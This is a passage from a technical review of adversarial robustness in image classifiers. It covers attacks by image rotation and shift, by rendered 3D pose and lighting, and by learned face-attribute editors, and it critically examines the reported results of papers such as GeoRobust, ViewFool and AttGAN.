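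The grid's shifts are 12 pixels apart on ImageNet, and its two-degree rotation steps move the corner of a 299-pixel photograph by about 7 pixels. Azulay and Weiss found that a shift of a single pixel could change the label, so a finer grid would almost certainly find more errors, and 31.42% is an upper bound on the worst-case accuracy. Yang and colleagues tested a finer search on smaller pictures, replacing the 775 transformations with 7,500. Accuracy fell by a further 1.3 to 2.5 points for three CIFAR-10 models trained to withstand rotation. The drop was small for a tenfold increase in computing, but the same may not hold for large photographs.

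### Ruling out the lost corners

Rotating a square picture by 30 degrees pushes about 15% of it out of the frame, so missing content alone might explain the errors. To test this, Engstrom and colleagues put each picture on a larger black canvas before transforming it, trained new models on the padded pictures so that black borders would not be new to them, and repeated the searches.

| Accuracy on the black canvas | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
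|---|---|---|
| Unaltered pictures | 91.81% | 73.60% |
| One random transformation | 70.23% | 46.59% |
| Worst-of-10 | 25.51% | 29.51% |
| Grid of 775 | 6.55% | 15.38% |

The CIFAR-10 model did slightly better than before but still misclassified nearly every picture. The ImageNet model's accuracy fell to 15.38%, from 31.42% when the corners were lost. Cropping therefore can't be the main cause of the errors. Most of the extra loss of accuracy on ImageNet seems to come from shifts, since a grid of shifts alone left 28.03% accuracy on the canvas and 60.42% without it. Azulay and Weiss similarly found that a one-pixel shift changed more labels when photographs were on a black background.

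A black canvas introduces a new artificial feature, because the edge between picture and canvas tilts with the picture, while the training pictures had only upright edges. When Engstrom and colleagues filled the gaps with a mirror image instead, the grid search still reduced the standard CIFAR-10 model's accuracy to 5.37%. Together, the two controls rule out lost content and black corners as the explanation, but not the slight blur that interpolation adds to every rotated picture, whatever the padding.

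### How small a transformation is enough

Testing within a fixed limit, such as 30 degrees of rotation, shows how many pictures fail in that range. *Manitest* (Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) instead measures how far a picture must move before the classifier changes its label. This requires a single measure of distance that combines degrees of rotation, pixels of shift and percentage changes in size. The pixel-by-pixel difference between the original and transformed pictures is a poor choice because it can stop growing as the picture moves further. Once a white bar on a black background has cleared its old position, moving it across the frame and turning it on its side doesn't increase the difference.

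Fawzi and Frossard instead break the transformation into many small steps and add up the pixel differences at each step to get the length of the route. The distance between the original and transformed pictures is the length of the shortest route, divided by the overall size of the picture's pixel values so that bright and dark pictures are comparable. A network's invariance score is the average distance to the nearest transformation that changes the label it assigns, so a higher score means a more robust network.

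Manitest finds that nearest transformation by searching outwards from the unaltered image over a grid of angles, shifts and scales. At each step it takes the closest unvisited point, classifies the image transformed that way, and stops when the label first changes. The procedure resembles Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm.

On MNIST, with rotations, shifts and scaling combined, a small convolutional network had an invariance score of 1.5 and a linear classifier 0.6. Accuracy and invariance did not always improve by similar amounts. On CIFAR-10, adding a third layer to a two-layer network raised the score strongly but reduced the error only from 25.0% to 22.7%. Even for the three-layer network, images with an average score or lower were hard to tell apart from the transformed versions that fooled it.

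The scores are probably too high because Manitest used a grid with angles 9 degrees apart. If the fooling angles are as scattered as Engstrom and colleagues found, the grid misses many of them and overestimates the distance to the nearest failure. A finer grid takes much more computation, which grows exponentially with the number of transformation parameters.

Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2017), in *Geometric robustness of deep networks*, replaced the grid with gradient steps, in a method called ManiFool. At each step, the method

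1. computes the direction in pixel space that most quickly lowers the score of the current label relative to a rival label;
2. keeps only the part of that direction that a tiny rotation, shift or change of scale could produce;
3. applies the corresponding transformation to the picture, and repeats from there until the label changes.

It runs once for each of the most probable rival labels and returns the smallest successful transformation. Kanbak and colleagues compared it with Manitest on 1,000 MNIST digits. A lower score is better because it means the search found a smaller transformation that fools the classifier.

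| Transformations allowed | Manitest score | Manitest time per digit | ManiFool score | ManiFool time per digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift | 1.54 | 2.7 s | 1.68 | 2.6 s |
| Rotation and shift | 1.33 | 23.9 s | 1.40 | 3.6 s |
| Scale and shift | 1.32 | 34.6 s | 1.41 | 6.2 s |
| Shift, rotation and scale | 1.25 | 29.5 s | 1.26 | 3.1 s |

ManiFool's transformations were only 1% to 9% larger than Manitest's, which seems to contradict the finding that gradient-based search fails for geometric transformations. ManiFool may do well because it has no fixed range to stay in, so it can keep moving until it finds an error, and because its momentum carries it over small dips in the loss. The test may also have favored it, since MNIST's loss surfaces have fewer peaks than those of photographs and Manitest's grid was coarse. Engstrom and colleagues doubted that ManiFool comes close to the true minimum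 on harder data. Kanbak and colleagues could not check this, because Manitest was too slow for ImageNet networks.

They did use ManiFool to compare such networks on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. Deeper networks were more invariant within each family of architectures, but not always across families. ResNet-18 was less invariant than VGG-16, which has fewer layers, and VGG-16 was less invariant than ResNet-50, which has fewer parameters. Random transformations gave a somewhat different ranking, so an average-case test can't reliably replace a worst-case one, even for ranking models.

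### Searching the whole range with an estimated bound

Grid search wastes most of its tries on transformations that don't fool the network. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes GeoRobust, a search that concentrates its tries where failure looks likely. It looks for the worst transformation, the one with the lowest margin, which is the network's score for the correct label minus its highest score for any other label. A negative margin means the network misclassifies the image.

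GeoRobust treats the allowed range as a box with one side for each parameter. It first tests the centre, which is the unaltered picture. It then cuts the box into thirds along each side and tests the centres of the new boxes. In every later round it divides the boxes whose centres have a low margin and the boxes large enough that a low margin could still lie somewhere inside. Every box is divided eventually, so the search can't stay trapped at one local optimum as a gradient search can.

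Wang and colleagues tested GeoRobust on a ResNet-50 that classified 74% of their ImageNet photographs correctly. They allowed rotations of up to 20 degrees, shifts of up to 22.4 pixels (a tenth of the picture's width) and size changes of up to 10%. Random search with 8,000 tries per photograph lowered accuracy to 49%. A grid of 100,000 transformations lowered it to 46% and took 251 seconds per photograph. GeoRobust reached the same 46% with about 1,300 tries in 4.5 seconds. With rotation and shift alone, GeoRobust also reached 46%, but the grid reached only 49%, so it had missed some errors. Scaling lowered accuracy from 74% to 59% on its own but added nothing on top of rotation and shift.

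GeoRobust also estimates how low the margin could go between the points it has tested. It takes the lowest margin found and subtracts the steepest slope seen so far times the distance from the centre of that box to its edge. If the lowest margin is 0.30, the steepest slope is 0.05 per degree and the box extends 2 degrees either side of its centre, the estimate is 0.30 − 0.05 × 2 = 0.20. Since that is above zero, Wang and colleagues count the photograph as verified.

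"Verified" is too strong a word, because the estimate is sound only if the search has already found the right box and no slope between the tested points is steeper than the ones it measured. The proof that GeoRobust converges is weaker evidence than its agreement with the very large grid, because the proof guarantees little at the budgets used in practice. After T rounds with n parameters, it guarantees that the lowest margin found is within K · (T + 1)^(−1/n) of the true lowest, where K is the steepest possible slope when each parameter's range is scaled to length 1. With four parameters and the maximum of 150 rounds, this bound is 29% of K, and halving it would take about sixteen times as many rounds.

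Wang and colleagues then ran the search on 18 ImageNet classifiers, combining rotation, shift and scaling. The table shows results for nine of them. The last column is the share of photographs that count as verified, so if the estimates are right, the true worst-case accuracy lies between the last two columns.

| Classifier | Parameters (millions) | Unaltered | After the search | Estimated lower limit |
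|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 22 | 64.4% | 10.6% | 9.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 26 | 78.4% | 54.0% | 31.1% |
| ResNet-152 | 60 | 79.4% | 53.8% | 46.2% |
| ViT, 32-pixel patches | 88 | 75.6% | 23.4% | 19.0% |
| ViT, 16-pixel patches | 86 | 81.4% | 41.2% | 34.2% |
| Large ViT, 16-pixel patches | 300 | 83.4% | 49.2% | 40.2% |
| Swin | 88 | 80.2% | 34.6% | 13.2% |
| BEiT, 16-pixel patches | 65 | 83.8% | 56.4% | 52.0% |
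| Large BEiT, 16-pixel patches | 230 | 85.6% | 65.6% | 58.2% |

They conclude that networks with more parameters are more robust. That holds within the ViT and BEiT families, but across families it is a loose trend at best. ResNet-50 kept more accuracy than the large ViT, which has more than ten times as many parameters. Sixteen extra layers probably don't explain the jump from 10.6% for ResNet-34 to 54.0% for ResNet-50, and much of it probably comes from differences in how the two networks were trained. Patch size may matter too, since of two ViTs with almost the same number of parameters, the one with smaller patches did far better.

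### How far the 2017 figures still hold

The best classifier in Wang and colleagues' comparison lost 20 percentage points to the worst transformation, while the ResNet-50 of Engstrom and colleagues lost 45. The figures are not directly comparable, because Wang and colleagues allowed smaller rotations. Still, it would be wrong to quote the ResNet-50's 31% as the worst-case accuracy of a modern ImageNet model.

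More recently, Shifman and Weiss tested both random and worst-case shifts of up to nine whole pixels on 1,000 photographs chosen so that the object always stayed in the frame. These shifts involve no interpolation, black border or lost object, so the usual artifacts cannot explain the errors.

| Model | Same label after a random shift | Same label after the worst shift |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (2015) | 91.6% | 69.8% |
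| OpenCLIP | 90.5% | 65.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L (2022) | 96.3% | 85.7% |
| DINOv2 | 95.9% | 84.2% |

The gap between random and worst shifts is about half as wide in ConvNeXt-L and DINOv2 as in ResNet-50. A random shift changed DINOv2's label for about 4% of photographs, and the worst shift changed it for about 16%.

No published work seems to report worst-case rotation accuracy for classifiers released since 2024, and the closest results measure other things. Qiu and colleagues compared the internal features of a picture with those of its rotated copy in CLIP, DINOv2, SigLIP and Qwen2.5-VL. The similarity fell as the angle grew in all four models, most steeply in DINOv2. Features can change without changing the label, so this shows only that the features of all four models depend on rotation. *Investigating the Semantic Robustness of CLIP-based Zero-Shot Anomaly Segmentation* (2024) reports a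 search for the worst angle for each picture, in systems that mark defects in photographs of objects. The worst angles were spread about evenly over the range, as expected, because the test used only objects with no natural upright position. Results might differ for photographs of dogs or cars.

The ranking of the search methods has held up better than the accuracy figures. *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (2026) compares them on a system that estimates an aircraft's position and orientation from camera images, with limits on camera roll ranging from 2 to 30 degrees. APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, did no better than random search, and GeoRobust found the most damaging angles at every limit. This system is not a classifier and the roll angle is a single parameter, but gradient search got stuck on poor local peaks, as it had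 in 2017. With one angle to vary, the gradient is unnecessary, because testing every tenth of a degree between −30 and 30 takes 601 runs of the network.

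## Rendered objects: pose and lighting changes with a known mechanism

With a 3D computer model of a bus, a graphics program called a renderer can draw the bus from any side and under any light, so an attacker can search directly over pose and lighting. Rotating a photograph of the bus only tilts the whole picture and can't show the bus from behind or lying on its roof.

### From a 3D model to a label

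A renderer produces the attacked image in five steps:

1. A mesh describes the object's surface as a list of triangles, each with three corner points in space. A texture, which is a flat picture wrapped around the mesh, gives the surface its colours.
2. Three angles (yaw, pitch and roll) turn every corner point. Three more numbers move the object sideways, up or down, and towards or away from the camera.
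3. The camera projects each point onto the image by dividing its position by its depth. A point one unit to the right of the centre lands at 0.2 if it is five units away and at 0.1 if it is ten units away.
4. The light sets the brightness of each triangle. On a matt surface, a triangle tilted 60 degrees away from the light is half as bright as one that faces it.
5. For every pixel, the renderer finds the nearest triangle and colours the pixel accordingly.

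The classifier f then labels the rendered image. The attribute vector α holds either the six pose numbers or the numbers that describe the light. The attacker changes α to maximise the loss L(f(R(α)), y), where R is the renderer, and keeps everything else in the scene fixed.

The fifth step is a problem for gradient methods because pixel colours can change abruptly. As a red bus turns against a grey background, a pixel at its outline jumps from red to grey, and the gradient does not capture this jump. The attacker can use a method that needs no gradients, estimate them by comparing two renders with slightly different poses, or use a differentiable renderer, which smooths or ignores the jumps so that the gradient of the loss can flow back to the scene.

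### Familiar objects in random poses

Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, used 3D models of 30 objects found in traffic, such as a school bus and a traffic light. They rendered the objects in random poses, with any rotation and a wide range of positions, and tested Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier with 77.45% accuracy on ordinary photographs. For the median object, it classified 3.09% of the renders correctly. Brighter or darker light made little difference.

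A person might not recognise the other 97% either. Some poses hide the features that identify an object, and correct answers clustered at positions near the camera, so many failures probably involved objects that appeared very small. Alcorn and colleagues call giving every possible pose a class label an ill-posed task.

In a second, more telling test, they started from poses that Inception-v3 classified correctly and changed one pose parameter at a time. The smallest change that caused an error was typically about 8 degrees of pitch, 9 of roll or 10 of yaw, a sideways move of 2 pixels, or a 5.4% change in the object's area. Most people would still recognise a fire engine after it tipped by 8 degrees.

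Alcorn and colleagues also compared ways of searching for a pose that produces one particular wrong label. For the median pair of object and target label, random search succeeded in 78% of trials, and gradient steps estimated from pairs of renders succeeded in 92%. Gradients from a differentiable renderer succeeded in only 32%, but that renderer drew cruder images, so its score is not directly comparable. The 92% seems to contradict the failure of gradient search on two-dimensional image rotations. One reason may be that random search is less likely to hit a chosen label than to cause any error at all. Gradient search also used more renders, about 1,800 for 100 steps, whereas 100 steps of random search tried 100 poses.

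Poses that Inception-v3 misclassified with high confidence also fooled ResNet-50 99.4% of the time. This is weaker evidence of a shared flaw than it appears, because if ResNet-50 also fails on about 97% of random poses, most of that agreement would occur by chance.

In *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, Abbas and Deny (2022) tested 38 networks on renderings of 17 objects, each turned about one axis at a time. Accuracy fell by 14.5 to 45.5 percentage points compared with upright objects, and rotation by 90 degrees did the most damage. Larger networks trained on more photographs did much better, and the most robust had learned from about 300 million images, with augmentations that included rotations and shears. When they combined rotation about all three axes with changes in size, the drop grew to between 24.5 and 78.2 points. For most networks,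 accuracy under both changes was close to the product of the accuracies under each. A network that is right 80% of the time after rotation and 70% after resizing would be right about 56% of the time after both.

### Gradients that reach the light and the shape

Liu, Tao and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls*, made the renderer differentiable by simplifying the physics. They assumed matt surfaces, distant light sources and light that bounces only once on its way to the camera. Under these assumptions the lighting depends only on direction, and they wrote it as a sum of smooth patterns over a sphere, known as spherical harmonics. With 49 patterns for each of three colours, the attacker sets 147 numbers, U, and repeats the step

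new U = U − γ · (∂C/∂I) · (∂I/∂U).

I is the rendered image, C is a cost that falls as the classifier becomes less confident in the correct label, and γ is the step size. The first derivative comes from the classifier and the second from the renderer. An attack usually took fewer than ten steps. The patterns are smooth, so the attacker can't add what amounts to pixel noise by projecting a fine speckle onto the object.

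Liu and colleagues also used the gradient to move the corner points of the mesh. Their renderer does not account for changes in which triangle is in front, so the gradient is accurate only for tiny movements. They first subdivided each mesh until it had more than 10,000 points, which gives the attacker over 30,000 coordinates to change. Because no single coordinate corresponds to an attribute a person could name, this is closer to a pixel attack than to an attribute attack. Alcorn and colleagues similarly compare it to repainting the surface.

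Liu and colleagues optimised lighting and shape attacks against five views of an object, then tested them on views they had not used. The altered lighting fooled the classifier on 64.2% of the unseen views, compared with only 3.6% for the altered shape, so lighting is the more practical threat to a moving camera. When they restricted the lighting attack to a three-parameter model of daylight, they still found images that fooled the classifier, but with more difficulty.

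### Rebuilding a real object from photographs

A photograph has no mesh, no depth and no view of the object's hidden sides, and it mixes the colour of the surface with the light that fell on it. An attacker who wants to target a real object this way must first reconstruct it, usually with a learned model.

Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2022), in *ViewFool*, used a neural radiance field (NeRF), a small network trained on about 100 images of one object. Given a point in space and a viewing direction, the network returns a colour and a density. The renderer follows a ray from the camera through each pixel and adds up the colours along it:

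pixel colour = Σ Tᵢ · oᵢ · cᵢ

Here cᵢ is the colour at point i, oᵢ is its opacity (computed from the density), and Tᵢ is the share of light that the points in front of it let through. Suppose a ray passes through three points with opacities 0.1, 0.8 and 0.5 and brightnesses 0.9, 0.2 and 0.6. The pixel's brightness is 1 × 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.18 × 0.5 × 0.6, or about 0.29. Training adjusts the network until such sums match the photographs.

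ViewFool then searches over three camera angles and three camera shifts. A single worst viewpoint would be of little use, because nobody can place a real camera exactly there and because the classifier's error might come from a flaw in the reconstruction. Dong and colleagues therefore look for a whole region of bad viewpoints, described by a probability distribution p, and maximise

average loss over p + λ · entropy of p.

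The entropy is larger when p is more spread out, and λ sets its weight. Backpropagating through the NeRF would have needed more than 300 GB of graphics memory for one 400-by-400 image, so the method estimated the gradient from the losses at 50 random viewpoints per step.

To measure the reconstruction error, they first ran the attack on 100 detailed 3D models, for which they could also draw the true view.

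| Accuracy | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary views | 80.7% | 79.3% |
| Random views of the reconstruction | 46.0% | 52.5% |
| Worst view found, on the reconstruction | 2% | 8% |
| Same view of the original 3D model | 9% | 12% |

The last two rows show that reconstruction flaws explain only a few of the errors. Dong and colleagues then photographed eight real objects with a phone, searched for the worst viewpoint of each, and filmed the object from around that viewpoint. ResNet-50 misclassified between 81% and 100% of the video frames for seven of them, including a school bus, a keyboard and a French loaf. It never failed on the eighth, an orange, which looks much the same from every side.

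They also built a test set, ImageNet-V, from 10,000 images at viewpoints that fooled ResNet-50. Of 40 classifiers, most scored 70% to 80% on ordinary views of the same objects, but none exceeded 50% on ImageNet-V. According to *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023), ViewFool doesn't find a diverse set of viewpoints that fool classifiers, because its single bell-shaped distribution can settle on one region and miss others. In *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023) replaced that distribution with a mixture of several.

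More recent attacks don't need a real object. *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) generates a 3D object from a text description and uses a differentiable renderer to steer the generator towards objects that a classifier gets wrong. The rendering step is still explicit, but because the object is generated, someone has to check that it still matches the description.

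### Are the renders to blame?

A classifier trained on photographs might fail on a render because the image looks artificial, whatever the pose, so the usual check is to render the same objects in ordinary poses. When Alcorn and colleagues did this, Inception-v3 classified 83.23% of the renders correctly, a higher accuracy than it achieved on ImageNet photographs. That figure is inflated because they had kept only the best 30 of about 100 object models. The comparison still isolates the effect of pose, since the successes and failures came from the same object models and renderer.

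Classifiers fail to recognise some 3D models even in easy poses. In *3DB*, Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021) built a rendering system for testing classifiers and tried a ResNet-18 on 16 household objects in easy poses against a white background. It classified the baseball and the lemon correctly every time but the mug only 13.4% of the time, compared with 42% for ImageNet photographs of mugs. In a later experiment they filled the mug with different mixtures of water, milk and coffee, and the label stayed constant for only 20.7% of viewpoints. They conclude that the classifier relies on the mug's contents. That may be right, but this mug is a poor test object because the classifier rarely recognises it.

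Their direct comparison with photographs is stronger. They took real objects with matching 3D models and, for each, chose five renders that the classifier got right and five that it got wrong. They then arranged the objects the same way in a real room and photographed them. The classifier was right or wrong on both the photograph and the render in 85% of cases, compared with about half expected by chance. Agreement was lower for metal objects such as a hammer, whose reflections are hard to render.

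Pose also affects accuracy on real images, though less than on rendered ones. Abbas and Deny tested their networks on video frames filmed by people walking around everyday objects. Accuracy was 5.2 points lower on average than on a standard set of photographs of the same classes. Walking around an object does not show it upside down, which probably explains much of the difference from the rendered results.

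ObjectNet, a test set that Barbu and colleagues published in 2019, contains real photographs of objects with deliberately varied rotations, backgrounds and camera viewpoints. Real photographs rule out rendering artefacts, but because they are fixed in advance, the test set measures average-case accuracy and can't be used to find the worst pose for a given object. The background also changes along with the pose, so a low score has more than one possible cause.

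### People and networks on the same images

The networks' errors on unusual poses would matter less if people made them too. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) tested 24 people and 12 models on the same renders of 51 kinds of object, upright and rotated. The viewer chose between two names, one correct, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. In the timed trials, a flickering checkerboard replaced the image after 40 or 150 milliseconds to cut off further processing.

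| Viewer | Upright | Unusual pose |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 ms | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five image classifiers, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

With unlimited time, people took about two seconds and made almost no errors. When they saw the image for only 40 milliseconds, they did about as badly as the image classifiers. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that the brain needs extra time to gather evidence or to send signals back to earlier visual areas, whereas the classifiers make a single forward pass. The experiment doesn't show which of these explanations is right.

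The choice of images somewhat favoured people over the classifiers, because nearly half of the rotated renders were ones that another network, EfficientNet, had misclassified. On the rest, people were still almost always right and the five classifiers averaged 80.0% accuracy, so the gap remains but is smaller than in the table.

The networks also tended to fail on the same images as one another, while people who saw each image for 40 milliseconds failed on different ones. All the image classifiers mistook a stretcher for a matchstick, perhaps because of its thin legs, but most people recognized it from its overall shape. People did worse on a jellyfish, whose outline resembles a lampshade.

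Gemini scored near human level in 2024, so not every vision-language model failed even then. The prompt gave the two names, which may have helped these models by letting them check each name against the image. People had the same chance to reconsider, but the image classifiers did not.

### Models of 2025 and 2026

Newer image models do considerably better on ObjectNet. *DINOv3* (2025) reports a gain of 13 percentage points over DINOv2, with a simple classifier trained on top of each model's features. SigLIP 2, a recent image-and-text model in the same comparison, scored 78.6% on ObjectNet, slightly below DINOv3, and 89.1% on ImageNet. This gap of about ten points between ordinary and deliberately varied photographs is much smaller than the rendered tests of 2018 would suggest, though these are average-case figures.

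Other recent tests measure whether a model represents 3D shape rather than whether it can name an object. In *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (2026), people and models had to find the object that didn't match the others across different views. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100% is perfect, people scored 78.9%, DINOv2 scored 28.5%, and VGGT, a model trained on several views of the same scene, scored 83.0%. VGGT uses DINOv2 to process its images, so the improvement comes from what it learned on top of those features. This suggests that training on many views, and not just on more photographs, could remedy pose failures.

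Mason, Gjølbye and colleagues (2025), in *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems*, found that the middle layers of vision transformers did better on these problems than the final layers. Some information about shape is apparently harder to recover from a network's output than from its middle layers. The task also became harder with more complex rotations and hidden parts, a pattern psychologists also find in people's reaction times.

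Vision-language models remain poor at judging how far an object has turned. In *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026), three open models answered 0, 90 or 180 degrees in 91.8% to 99.6% of cases, and mostly kept doing so even without the image. Proprietary models showed a similar preference for these angles. The open models' accuracy was 22% to 25%, against 11% for guessing. As with the flat rotations in *RotBench*, a model that misjudges the angle may still label the object correctly.

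## Learned editors: attacking through an attribute that has no formula

A renderer can show a bus from behind because somebody has built a 3D model of the bus. No such program exists for adding glasses to a face in a photograph or making it look older, so an attacker needs a learned editor to make these changes. The attacks of 2019 used face editors with a few sliders. More recent attacks use diffusion models, which can edit almost any photograph by following a written instruction.

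### Encoding, separating and decoding

A face editor consists of two networks. The encoder turns a picture x into a code z, a much shorter list of numbers, and the decoder rebuilds the picture from z and an attribute vector α. *Fader Networks* (Lample, Zeghidour and colleagues, 2017) compresses a color photograph of 256 by 256 pixels, which takes 196,608 numbers to store, into a code of 2,048. To add glasses, the user encodes the photograph, keeps z, changes the glasses entry of α from 0 to 1 and decodes. Values between 0 and 1 also work, although the training labels are only yes or no, so the user can vary each attribute gradually.

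Editors are hard to train because collections such as CelebA, about 200,000 portraits labelled with 40 yes-or-no attributes, have no matching pictures of the same person with and without glasses. The networks can therefore only learn to rebuild each portrait from its own code and attributes. But the code of a face with glasses already contains the glasses, so the decoder can rebuild the portrait without using α, and then moving the slider doesn't change the picture.

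An older method takes the average code of faces with blond hair, subtracts the average code of faces without it, and adds the difference to the code of a new face. When He, Zuo and colleagues (2017) tried this on three men in *AttGAN*, all three edited faces looked like women, because most of the blond people in the training portraits are women. An editor therefore has to separate an attribute from the traits that usually accompany it.

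### Three ways to keep the rest of the face fixed

Lample and colleagues remove the attribute from the code. They train an extra network, the discriminator, to predict the attributes from z, and they train the encoder to make that prediction fail. The encoder and decoder together minimise

rebuilding error − λ · log P(wrong attributes | z),

where P is the probability that the discriminator gives to the wrong attributes. Once z no longer reveals whether the person wears glasses, the decoder can get that information only from α.

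If the weight λ is too large, the encoder removes more than the attribute and the picture blurs, but if it is too small, the slider has little effect. Lample and colleagues had to raise λ slowly from 0 to 0.0001 over the first 500,000 training steps. When they asked people to judge faces in which the smile had been switched, people saw the intended expression in 97.1% of the pictures but judged only 31.4% to be real photographs, compared with 87.0% of actual photographs. Edits that opened or closed the mouth looked more natural (79.0%) but produced the intended change less often (66.2%).

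He and colleagues argue that removing the attribute from the code throws away information that the decoder needs. They leave the code alone and check the output instead, with three terms in the training loss:

- A classifier trained on real portraits checks whether the edited face has the requested attributes.
- The rebuilding error compares the original with the face decoded from its own attributes.
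- A discriminator penalises edited faces that do not look like real portraits.

He and colleagues also trained the editor with each term removed in turn. Without the rebuilding error, the faces had the right attributes but became different people. Without the discriminator, the output was almost the unedited face plus some noise, which was enough to make the attribute classifier predict the requested attributes. The editor had learned to produce something like a pixel attack instead of an edit. Even the full method doesn't guarantee that the rest of the face stays the same, because the rebuilding error applies only to portraits decoded with their own attributes. They suggest that the ability to preserve the face carries over to edited portraits because the same networks do both tasks.

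Li, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Latent Space Factorisation and Manipulation via Matrix Subspace Projection*, use linear algebra. They train a matrix M with one row per attribute, so that Mz gives the attribute values. Training also drives the rows of M to be perpendicular and of length 1, which makes it possible to split z exactly into an attribute part, Mᵀ(Mz), and a remainder. An edit replaces the attribute part:

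new z = z + Mᵀ(new α − Mz).

Suppose the code has only two numbers, z = (1, 0.5), and the single row of M, for glasses, is (0.6, 0.8). Then Mz = 0.6 + 0.4 = 1, so the person wears glasses. Setting the attribute to 0 gives the new code (1, 0.5) − (0.6, 0.8) = (0.4, −0.3). The rest of the code is its component along the perpendicular direction, (0.8, −0.6), which is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 before the edit and 0.32 + 0.18 = 0.5 after it.

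To find M, Li and colleagues add two terms to the rebuilding error:

‖Mz − α‖² + ‖z − Mᵀα‖².

The first makes the attribute part match the labels. The second keeps the remainder small, which discourages the encoder from storing another copy of the attributes there. The method needs no discriminator to separate the attributes, so it avoids the delicate schedule for λ.

The separation is exact only in the code, because the decoder is a neural network that can turn a change in the glasses direction into a change in the jaw if the two go together in the training portraits. Li and colleagues show such side effects in several earlier editors. In one example, adding glasses made the face look older, and in another, a new hair colour came with different skin, eyebrows and lips. They point out that an editor trained on a single label can't separate "glasses" from "glasses and older", so they train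 on all 40 CelebA attributes at once, which gives age its own entry in α. This helps only with labelled attributes. When an attack has side effects, α understates how much the image has changed.

### Joshi and colleagues' attack step by step

Joshi and colleagues connected the output of a trained face editor G to the input of the classifier they wanted to fool. The search then runs as follows:

1. The editor produces G(x, α) from the photograph x and a starting attribute vector α.
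2. The classifier scores the edited photograph. The attack computes the margin between the scores of the correct label and its closest rival, and counts a negative margin as zero.
3. Backpropagation through the classifier gives the slope of the margin with respect to every pixel of the edited photograph. Backpropagation through the editor then combines these slopes into one slope for each attribute.
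4. The attack moves α a small step in the direction that lowers the margin. The weights of both networks and the original photograph stay the same.
5. The search stops when the label changes or the steps run out.

(The printed formula has the two scores in step 2 the other way round, which would make the loss zero while the classifier is still right. This is presumably a slip.)

The third step makes this an attribute attack, because the attacker changes pixels only through the slider, however strongly any single pixel affects the margin. Suppose the edited photograph had only three pixels, and raising them changed the margin at rates of 0.2, −0.1 and 0.4. If moving the glasses slider up changed the same pixels at rates of −0.5, 0.1 and −0.3, the margin would change with the slider at a rate of 0.2 × (−0.5) + (−0.1) × 0.1 + 0.4 × (−0.3) = −0.23. Moving the slider up by 0.1 would then lower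 the margin by about 0.023.

Joshi and colleagues tested four set-ups: a single-attribute Fader Network, a Fader Network trained on three attributes together, a chain of three single-attribute Fader Networks, and AttGAN. They attacked a gender classifier with 99.7% test accuracy. Each figure in the table is the accuracy on 500 randomly chosen test photographs. The last column comes from a worst-of-10 attack on α.

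| Editor | Attributes | Optimised search | Ten random edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fader, one attribute | Eyeglasses | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Fader, one attribute | Age | 35.0% | 96.0% |
| Fader, one attribute | Nose shape | 14.0% | 90.0% |
| Fader, three attributes | Eyeglasses, chubbiness, pale skin | 3.0% | 89.0% |
| Fader, three attributes | Age, chubbiness, pale skin | 1.0% | 81.0% |
| Fader, three attributes | Eyeglasses, age, smiling | 3.0% | 87.0% |
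| Chain of Faders | Eyeglasses, age, nose shape | 18.0% | 55.6% |
| Chain of Faders | Age, nose shape, eye shape | 20.0% | 93.0% |
| AttGAN | Eyeglasses, age, pale skin, moustache, hair colour | 70.4% | 32.8% |
| AttGAN | The same five and eyebrows | 39.4% | 40.4% |

Joshi and colleagues are inconsistent about one row, since they list nose shape in their results but describe that experiment as changing skin complexion.

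With Fader Networks, the optimised search did far more damage than ten random edits, whereas for rotations on CIFAR-10, gradient search was no better than one random guess. This may be because an editor's output changes more smoothly with a slider than a warped image does with an angle, since a slider doesn't push source positions across rows of pixels. Another possible explanation is that the gradient search reached extreme slider settings that the random draws did not cover, because the published algorithm has no step that returns α to a fixed range.

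### Why random edits beat the search on AttGAN

In the row with five AttGAN attributes, ten random edits reduced accuracy to 32.8%, while the optimised search reduced it only to 70.4%. On at least 188 of the 500 photographs, then, the random edits found an error that the optimised search missed. Joshi and colleagues note this exception but do not explain it. The most likely cause is that the search gets stuck on a low peak of the loss, as gradient search does on rotations. The loss may also be nearly flat between attribute values of 0 and 1, because AttGAN trains only on those two values, although He and colleagues found that the pictures change gradually between them.

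The row with six attributes is no better for the optimised search, because a gap of one percentage point is only five photographs. The search's reported accuracy of 39.4% also can't be the true worst case. An attacker with six attributes can leave the eyebrows alone and make any of the five-attribute edits, so if the allowed ranges are the same, worst-case accuracy is at most 32.8%.

This weakens one of the paper's main conclusions. Joshi and colleagues take the fall in accuracy from 70.4% to 39.4% as evidence that an extra attribute makes the attack much stronger, but random edits became slightly less damaging on the same two sets. Much of the gain probably came from the search getting stuck less often. The chain of Fader Networks raises a similar doubt. With eyeglasses, age and nose shape it left 18.0% accuracy, more than the 14.0% left by nose shape alone, though the comparison isn't exact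 because each extra network in the chain also re-encodes the picture. The three-attribute Fader Networks are better evidence that extra attributes help, as every one of them left 3% accuracy or less. But eyeglasses and age overlap with gender, which may inflate the success rate, and this problem is greater for the AttGAN sets, which include a moustache.

### Diffusion editors

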